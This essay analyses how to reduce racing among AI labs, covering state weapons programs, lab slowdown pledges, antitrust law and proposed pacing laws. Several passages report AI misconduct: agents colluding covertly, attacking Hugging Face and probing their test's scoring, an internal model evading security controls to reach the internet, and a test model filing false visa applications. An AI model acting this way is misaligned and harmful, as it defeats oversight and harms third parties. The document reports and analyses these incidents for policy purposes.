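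Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, quit the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, apparently the only scientist to leave once the German threat had faded. Accounts of his reasons differ slightly. He told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the news about Germany made him decide to leave. According to an interview summary at Digital Commonwealth, he left after learning that the bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. The Nuclear Museum also reports that he was shocked at a dinner in March 1944 when, by his account, Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

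Rotblat did not publish his story until 1985. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, which discusses a session on Rotblat's life, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) warns that the story is more complicated than the usual version about conscience. Rotblat's memory of a remark from 40 years earlier is therefore limited evidence of Groves's aims.

The secrecy around his departure may matter more for an AI project. Security officials threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues why he was leaving, so he said he wanted to be nearer his family. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he could publicly accuse the company of racing, and a colleague could publicly reply. In a secret national project, staff might never learn that someone had quit over safety.

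### Quieter programs and a biased record

These cases may exaggerate how often state programs have fierce internal rivalries. Feuding designers and generals leave memoirs, angry memos and congressional testimony, so historians have more to write about them than about people who cooperate. Much of the Soviet evidence comes from people who wanted to explain why they had lost. A fair count would list all large state technology programs and check how many had serious internal competition. Without that count, we can say only that state ownership does not reliably prevent such competition.

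Some programs had little internal rivalry. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear reactor program for more than 30 years and firmly controlled its laboratories and contractors. The program has operated hundreds of reactors without a known reactor accident, despite Cold War pressure to put submarines to sea. A single organization can evidently be careful in an international race if its leader insists on it.

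Britain's nuclear weapons program shows that less rivalry does not guarantee safety. Britain had one main weapons laboratory, at Aldermaston, and by 1957 its leaders wanted a hydrogen bomb before an expected ban on testing. To make more material for the bomb, engineers altered the fuel in the Windscale reactors, which narrowed the safety margin. One of the reactors caught fire that October. The fire began during a routine heating procedure, so haste may not have been the main cause. But the pressure for more material came from an international deadline, not a British competitor.

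The record could also be biased in the other direction, because when a merger ends a useful competition, nobody sees the design the losing team would have produced. If Congress had never supported Livermore, historians might now describe Los Alamos as an efficient single laboratory, without knowing that the Navy could have had a smaller warhead sooner.

### What would set AI teams against each other

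Several choices in the design of a merged AI project would make internal rivalry more likely:

- **Keeping the old labs intact.** If former OpenAI and Anthropic staff stayed in separate buildings under their old leaders, they would probably keep their old loyalties as well.
- **Allowing several sponsors.** A team that lost an argument with the director could look for support from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy or Congress, much as Glushko found allies in the Communist Party.
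- **Giving teams the same task.** Two groups told to build the most capable general model would have a contest much like Thor and Jupiter, with each trying to finish first.
- **Judging teams by results that are easy to exaggerate.** A team could tune its model to a well-known test or promise an early date, and careful colleagues would look slow.
- **Keeping teams' work secret from each other.** Better security might require some of this, but it would also hide duplicate work and known dangers.

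A director could borrow from the better cases by giving teams different problems and having each look for flaws in the others' models. One team might make models more capable while another, with the power to delay a training run, tried to prove them unsafe. The director would also need to close losing projects and move their staff and computers elsewhere. Closing AI projects matters for safety as well as cost, because a rejected model, unlike a warhead design that exists only on paper, may already be able to break into other computers.

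Competition for computing power would be the hardest kind to remove. The project could give most of its chips to only one training run at a time, so a team that spent an extra month on safety tests might lose its turn.

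## Voluntary agreements between rival labs and antitrust law

The pressure to race might also fall without a merger. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each promised to slow down as long as the others did, each could spend longer on safety without falling behind the other two. In September 2026 the heads of all three labs publicly backed a slowdown, and six days later four subscribers sued the companies over it.

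### Why rivals must be able to check

A lab that slows down only if its competitors do needs a way to check whether they have. Suppose, using invented scores, that two labs agree to hold back for 26 weeks. Each lab scores 1 point for every week in which both hold back. A lab that secretly goes ahead while the other holds back scores 3 points a week. Once the cheating is discovered, both labs race again and neither scores any more points.

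Keeping the promise to the end is worth 26 points, so a lab gains by cheating only if it can keep the cheating secret for about nine weeks or longer. When eight weeks remain, it gains if it can keep the cheating secret for three weeks. An agreement with a fixed end date therefore gets weaker as the date approaches, unless the labs can detect cheating very quickly.

Outsiders can easily see when a lab postpones a release, but they cannot easily tell when it starts training a model, or whether an unreleased model is already helping to design the next one. A lab could therefore keep a promise to delay releases while racing in private.

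### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, a statement of its principles. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger, it said, might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

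OpenAI's charter does not define which projects qualify or what counts as close, as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a study of how antitrust law affects cooperation between labs. The clause was still in the charter when Felstead quoted it in November 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have ever acted on it.

The autumn of 2026 would have been a natural time to discuss the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a careful lab that is close to AGI. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic was winning the AI race, and it has always presented itself as unusually careful. OpenAI kept competing. The charter lets OpenAI judge both conditions, so it could reasonably say that nobody was close enough to AGI or that Anthropic was not careful enough. A rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely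 on a promise like that.

### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on September 12. He wrote that two things had convinced him the industry had to slow down: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

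METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated that attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test and believed they were isolated from each other, but they were communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

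The damage was small, but Amodei was alarmed that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's models had been involved in similar but less severe incidents, and he wanted every frontier lab to act as if its own models had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

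He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside experts, such as METR's, roughly the access an employee has. They check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
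- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

He did not propose stopping the training of models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

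### How rivals and critics responded

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab SpaceXAI, all backed Amodei's call, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). Altman supported federal safety requirements but said the labs could start work without waiting for a law.

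An executive gives up very little by expressing public support. Musk had also signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he announced his own AI company less than four months later.

Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first. For example, Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any part that got in its way.

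Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose huge fines. Nobody requires Anthropic to let the evaluator METR in. Evaluators would not be independent if Anthropic's backers paid them as much as its engineers earn. If they earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

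This objection is strong against relying on embedded evaluators to make a lab safe, but weaker against using them to support an agreement between labs, because rivals can punish cheating by racing again. The evaluators would not need the power to fine anyone, but they would need to be free to tell the other labs what they had seen, and Anthropic could still remove them.

METR's first results show both the value and the limits of this access. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. A rival could not have learned this from Anthropic's releases alone. But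 Anthropic may have welcomed the finding, since it was about to sell its shares and investors like fast progress.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in a federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, want to represent subscribers nationwide.

The plaintiffs' case rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law that forbids agreements "in restraint of trade." In the textbook violation, competitors agree to produce less so that they can charge more. The plaintiffs say the labs made this kind of agreement about quality. Subscribers pay for models that keep improving, so they get less for their money if the labs agree to slow the improvements. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

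They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public," and rely mainly on these statements:

| Date | Statement | How the plaintiffs use it |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown and says the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions | As an offer, and as proof that he knew the legal risk |
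| September 14 | Altman says OpenAI will not wait for an exemption | As proof that OpenAI went ahead anyway |
| September 15 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, says it has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | As confirmation of the deal |

The waiver that Amodei wanted does not exist. The plaintiffs point out that Congress has passed no exemption and no agency has ordered the labs to slow down. They also cite the employees' July 2026 statement about competitive pressure. They object to the labs deciding together to slow down. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

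The labs have some good answers. Praising a rival's essay does not mean agreeing to follow it, and the work Lehane mentioned may have been about safety methods instead of speed. Amodei also calls for government action in much of his essay, and courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the supposed deal had harmed them, which could be difficult because OpenAI released new models in both September and November.

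Labs can't protect an agreement from antitrust law just by negotiating it in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only competitor how the two companies could end a price war. Although its reason would be much better, a lab that announced "we will delay for three months if Google does" would be making a similar kind of offer.

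The lawsuit could also help answer whether the labs are racing. If the judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the labs' internal messages and launch schedules. If they proved that the labs slowed down together, they would show that an agreement can reduce racing without a merger. But antitrust class actions often take many months to get past the first motion to dismiss, so labs that are choosing this winter whether to coordinate will probably have to decide without a ruling.

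### What antitrust law already permits

Courts treat a few kinds of agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A lab that wants to slow down with its rivals therefore has to consider which test a court would use.

Felstead applies these tests to a plan for coordinated pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. Under the plan, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops developing it and similar models. Other labs hear about the failure and stop work on similar models too, and all of them resume once they have adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organize this:

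| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to pause when any of them finds a dangerous capability | High, because a court may treat it as a restriction on output |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the labs' case |
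| Legal requirement | A law or regulation tells the labs when to pause | None for labs that pause because the law requires it |

Antitrust risk is greatest for contracts, the arrangement under which labs could most easily rely on each other. Under a contract, each lab knows what the others will do, but that shared commitment also makes the contract an agreement in restraint of trade. Voluntary pausing is legally safe because no lab can count on the others to pause. OpenAI's charter clause has the same problem. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but it could assist a rival only with that rival's consent, which might turn the decision into an illegal agreement.

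Labs can cooperate on safety in many ways without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Felstead thinks that joint safety tests, reports of dangerous incidents and shared methods for controlling models would probably survive an antitrust challenge. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Several labs also exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members that year included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These exchanges could make models safer, but they would do little to relieve the pressure to race, because a lab that stopped to investigate a rival's accident would still fall behind.

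Antitrust law also limits what companies can tell each other. Future release dates are commercially sensitive, and sharing them can help competitors collude, but they are also some of the most useful facts for a lab that wants to know whether its rivals have slowed down. An outside evaluator could report whether a lab had kept its promise without revealing its plans.

### Proposals for a safe harbor

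A safe harbor is a rule that protects companies from legal claims if they meet certain conditions. Felstead surveys several ways to create one for AI safety:

- **A change to the law on joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already guarantees that courts will judge research ventures by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government in advance can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times as much. But the Act does not protect agreements to restrict output. Congress could add an exception for pauses that have a time limit, respond to a specific danger and are open to review.
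- **An exemption for sharing information.** A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and help in dealing with the risks of frontier models.
- **New guidelines.** The Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew them. They could write new ones that cover AI safety. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, opposed the withdrawal.
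- **Advance review.** Labs can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond.

Guidelines and advance reviews would be quickest because they do not need Congress, but they would not have prevented *Buist v. Anthropic*. Companies can learn from them what the government intends to do, but private plaintiffs can still sue. A lab's lawyers might therefore advise against a joint pause even if the Justice Department did not object.

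The Defense Production Act is another option because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. The attorney general would have to find that a less restrictive arrangement would not work, and a court might doubt that a law meant to increase production for national defense covers an agreement to limit it. But this part of the Act does not expire with the rest in December.

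In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." Their suspicion is reasonable, because a few companies that can legally agree to slow down could also use the agreement to protect their profits or keep out newcomers. An exemption for specific safety pauses, with public notice and an end date, would be harder to abuse than a general one. It would also do less to end the race, since labs would return to full speed when each pause ended.

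### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic's largest concession so far is postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on November 30. Ortutay reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards during the delay. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft.

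Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, Anthropic is giving up roughly an eighth to a quarter of its lead over China. If the lead is only three months, as Raschka estimates, six weeks is nearly half of it.

But a six-week delay in pretraining may set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. It can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning, and its researchers can use the time to plan a better run. The delay is also small compared with the speedup in METR's estimate. A lab that moves twice as fast as it did a year earlier, but loses six weeks of the year, still makes nearly 1.8 times as much progress.

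Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei described the wait as an experiment and a small first step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement, which would have no human guidance. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

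If Anthropic trained such a model every 90 days and had to finish each wait before starting work on the next model, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16%, a 60-day wait would lengthen it by two-thirds, and a 90-day wait would double it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The gap between 14 days and 60 may reflect how much delay Anthropic is willing to accept while its competitors are free to continue.

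The announcement does not seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to other news, including reports of a major result in cryptography, so one day's trading is weak evidence. But if investors continue to accept delays, labs will have less reason to blame their haste on them.

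Anthropic hopes to influence its rivals by example as well as by agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice. This kind of "race to the top" needs no contract and should raise no antitrust problem.

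Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages other labs to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's precautions are badly inadequate. He also notes, correctly, that a lab can set an example from second place, but it probably still needs a competitive model, since few researchers would turn down a frontier lab for one that had fallen far behind.

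### OpenAI's capability limit

OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet, Lotz reports. Then, hours after Amodei announced his delay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

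Labs that agree to limit AI capability need a way to measure it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the chance improves to one in two. Labs could calculate perplexity soon after pretraining, before turning the model into a product, and an auditor could test every lab's models on the same secret text.

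Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

That last objection is especially serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A lab that had reached the limit could keep racing by giving the same model more reinforcement learning. This kind of training rewards success, so it can also teach models to please or deceive whoever grades them. The limit could therefore push labs toward a more dangerous way of improving their models.

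Labs could instead combine perplexity with tests of hacking, AI research and long tasks, though each extra test would be another thing to argue about. A signed agreement to respect any such limit would also be legally risky because, according to Felstead, coordinated limits on capabilities could count as restrictions on output. OpenAI's proposal would be much safer for the companies if a government imposed it.

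### Whether racing has fallen, and what a merger would add

The recent delays and Anthropic's move of staff to safety work are not evidence that an agreement works, though we would expect to see such steps if racing pressure had weakened. Anthropic acted alone and did not make its delay conditional on anyone else's, while OpenAI was responding to its own model's behavior. Anthropic was also ahead when it acted, and a leader risks less by waiting than a follower does. A lab extending its delay because a rival had matched it would be better evidence. If OpenAI or Google postponed a comparable training run in January, and Anthropic then waited longer, racing pressure between firms would probably have fallen. If Anthropic resumed early because neither had followed, that would suggest the pressure had not weakened.

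Labs that merged would not have to check on each other. The merger would also end their problem under section 1 of the Sherman Act, since a company cannot conspire with itself. But the Clayton Act forbids mergers that would substantially reduce competition, so the labs would probably need Congress to approve the merger. If Congress were willing to do that, it could instead pass a narrow safe harbor for voluntary agreements between labs.

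An agreement could also include developers that would be hard to bring into an American merger, such as Mistral in France or Google DeepMind's researchers in London. Amodei's second step covers labs in every democracy, and his third would extend coordination to China. Embedded evaluators could give Beijing some evidence that American labs had slowed down, if Beijing trusted the evaluators, but a secret national project would be unlikely to admit them.

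## Laws that would slow every developer at once

A promise to slow down protects a lab only while its rivals keep the same promise. A law can discourage every American lab from racing while leaving them as separate companies that compete for customers. Such a law matters most for a company that would never make the promise or would break it. Scientific American quoted one skeptic who said that, even leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk has since backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but a law would bind him whether or not he meant it.

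### How a penalty changes the choice

Suppose two labs each decide whether to go slowly or race. The table shows invented scores for each outcome, first without a rule and then with a rule that lowers a racing lab's score by 2 points on average.

| What the labs do | No rule | Rule with an average penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 3 each | 3 each |
| A races, B goes slowly | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 0 |
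| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

Without the rule, each lab gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both went slowly. The rule makes racing lose each lab a point, whatever the other does, so both go slowly.

The average penalty is the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and here it has to be more than 1 point. The punishment must therefore exceed 2 points if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 points if they catch a tenth. If the labs are really in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather go slowly as long as the other does, a weaker penalty could work, because each lab mainly needs confidence that the other will go slowly too.

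A limit shared by all labs can also reduce the danger more than a partial merger. In Gan's model, applying the same research limit to three labs reduced the danger far more than cutting their number to two.

Adding a foreign lab that American law does not bind leaves the penalty unchanged, so each American lab still does best by obeying. But the foreign lab might take the lead while the American labs go slowly. If each American lab scores 3 when they go slowly and keep the lead, 0 when they go slowly and lose it, and 1 when Congress repeals the rule and they race and stay ahead, then keeping the rule is better as long as the chance of losing the lead is below two-thirds. If officials fear a foreign victory enough to score it at −3 instead of 0, that threshold falls to one-third.

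Like a merger, a law therefore moves the decision about whether to race China from the labs to Congress and the president, who could still choose to race.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposed five principles for AI legislation in his November 30 essay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The last column gives each rule's likely effect on racing.

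| Principle | What the law would require | Likely effect on racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A study of the dangers whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Small, though every lab would have to spend time on it |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a release, a training run or internal use | A lab could no longer reach customers first by skipping tests |
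| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with roughly an employee's access | Cheating would be easier to catch |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model can help to improve future models | A new model would speed up research less quickly |
| Pacing the frontier | Limits on capability that rise only as safety and security improve | Better safeguards would become the way to move ahead |

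In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. He wanted the government to be able to block a model's deployment. By November he also wanted it to be able to stop training, which would cover labs that raced in private.

### A wait before AI improves AI

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. If two labs finish similar models two weeks apart and both wait 60 days, the leader is still two weeks ahead. The wait therefore keeps the reward for finishing first, but a lab loses less by testing for safety. A lab that now tests a model for six weeks before its researchers can use it gives up six weeks of faster research. Under the law, it would have to wait that long anyway.

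Two recent publications estimate how much time this would gain: *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026), and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, by Gould and Bostock (2026). Both use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.

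| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3½ to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are fairly short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei hoped pacing would gain "an extra year or two," and the proposed wait falls far short of that. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. His group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

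The law would also have to define a model "with significantly greater capabilities." If the definition were loose, a lab could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. In his figures, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion to start the clock only when a lab releases the model to the public. Patel argues that using a powerful model to build its successor is riskier than selling it, so a lab that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model should not use it for research either. His version would be easier to check, because everyone can see a release date. It would also stop labs from using a secret model to pull ahead. But a lab in a hurry might release a model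 before it is ready in order to start the clock, and Chinese labs could begin copying it sooner.

Even Amodei's version could use up the American lead. Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay is about a month longer than Raschka's estimate of how far the best Chinese model trails. If Chinese labs kept up the frontier's former pace without newer American models to copy, they could reach superintelligence first. But the delay would be shorter than the 6 to 12 months Amodei gives as the upper end of the American lead.

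### Permission to release and permission to train

Mandatory testing would relieve the pressure of release dates. OpenAI could not beat Google to market by cutting a test short if both needed a pass from the same examiner. The labs might compete for an early appointment instead, so the examiner would need enough staff to avoid a long queue.

In his June essay, Amodei proposed limiting the tests to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. Private testers could grow faster than an agency, but labs might choose the most lenient one unless the government assigned each lab a tester.

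A stricter law would make labs ask a central body for permission before training a much stronger model. Parekh (2026) argues in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei's proposals on testing and capability limits together come close to "a license to train." The government could stop a training run because a model's safeguards had not kept up with its abilities, even if no disaster was imminent. This design would probably reduce racing the most, because a lab could not get ahead by building its next model without permission.

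A capability limit is also the hardest option to write into law, since nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. A central body could check the model at several points during training and stop the run if the model crossed a limit. The body could also restrict the computing power that a lab may use for AI research. Amodei suggested both methods in September but now prefers capability limits, because they reward labs for making models safer.

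Lifland disagrees and prefers limits on computing power. He also thinks arguments over which models to block are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still poor. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can decide whether a model is dangerous, so such limits would probably be easier to enforce. But they would treat careful and careless labs alike, and better methods would let both do more with the same chips. Lifland nonetheless supports giving the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks.

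In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that no one has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it. If specialists don't work out a good version soon, he expects policymakers to adopt a flawed one after the next scare.

### What the law requires in December 2026

American states have passed the main laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. A fine of that size would matter little to OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September.

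The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers and to restrict or withdraw their models from the European market. The Act also covers Chinese models sold in Europe. But neither the EU nor the three states make a lab wait between models or get permission to train one.

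Washington has relied mainly on voluntary measures. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the pact has four layers of controls and audits, which include independent board oversight and evaluation by outsiders. The pact mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start," while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

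Ten days later, the Super Intelligence Force took a firmer line. Anthropic had told the government that one of its test models had submitted 20 false visa applications through a State Department website. A false tip about a homicide had also gone to the Philadelphia police. The task force responded that all AI companies must immediately report such incidents and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional." Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement gave no details of enforcement or penalties.

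The statement cites a memorandum of understanding with the labs but no law that requires the reports, so its legal force is doubtful. Even with penalties, a duty to report would not directly slow any developer. The reports could help regulators decide when to intervene, though a lab that expected public criticism might search less thoroughly for incidents.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It ordered a report on AI risks and planned an early-warning system for incidents at the labs, but its members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

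### The new Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority and that senators were working on comprehensive legislation. Bills left over from 2026 lapse when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. These include the bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems.

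Trump could veto whatever passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects a veto, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction" and may cooperate on safety. Cohen's forecast seems more likely for a law that limits the speed of AI development, since the president has resisted much weaker rules, though another serious incident could change that.

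The parties also disagree about state laws. The White House's legislative proposal would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in the AGORA policy database, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress stays deadlocked, California could tighten its own rules, and a lab could not easily avoid them while its researchers worked in San Francisco.

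### Compared with a merger

The table compares a well-enforced federal limit with a full merger of the leading American labs.

| | Common limit | Merger |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure between American developers | Falls for whatever the law limits, including at Amazon and new startups, but continues over products, staff and anything the law leaves out | Falls more among the merged labs, but may return between teams or from outsiders |
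| Signal to China | Washington is restraining its own companies | Washington may be preparing to win |
| Verification | Inspectors must watch several labs, but can publish what they find | One director can see everything, but a secret project would show China very little |
| Reversibility | Congress can repeal the law or give it an end date | Separating the staff, designs and data centers again would be slow and expensive |

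A common limit would send China a better signal because Chinese state television has already asked Washington to prove that its rules bind American companies. But Amodei would combine the limit with tighter controls on chips, Chinese access to foreign data centers and the copying of American models. Beijing could welcome the limit and still see the package as another attempt to hold China back.

Those controls might protect the lead during a slowdown of a few months. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's similar view that a meaningful slowdown would have to involve well-resourced labs "in multiple countries." A merger would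 face the same limit, but a published law could more easily become the model for a treaty than a classified project could.

A law that slows every developer is a safer experiment than a merger because Congress can easily repeal it, but for the same reason it may not last. A single alarming AI model from China could persuade Congress to drop the law. Because the American labs would still be separate, they would go back to racing each other as well as China.

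### Outdated rules, incumbents and capture

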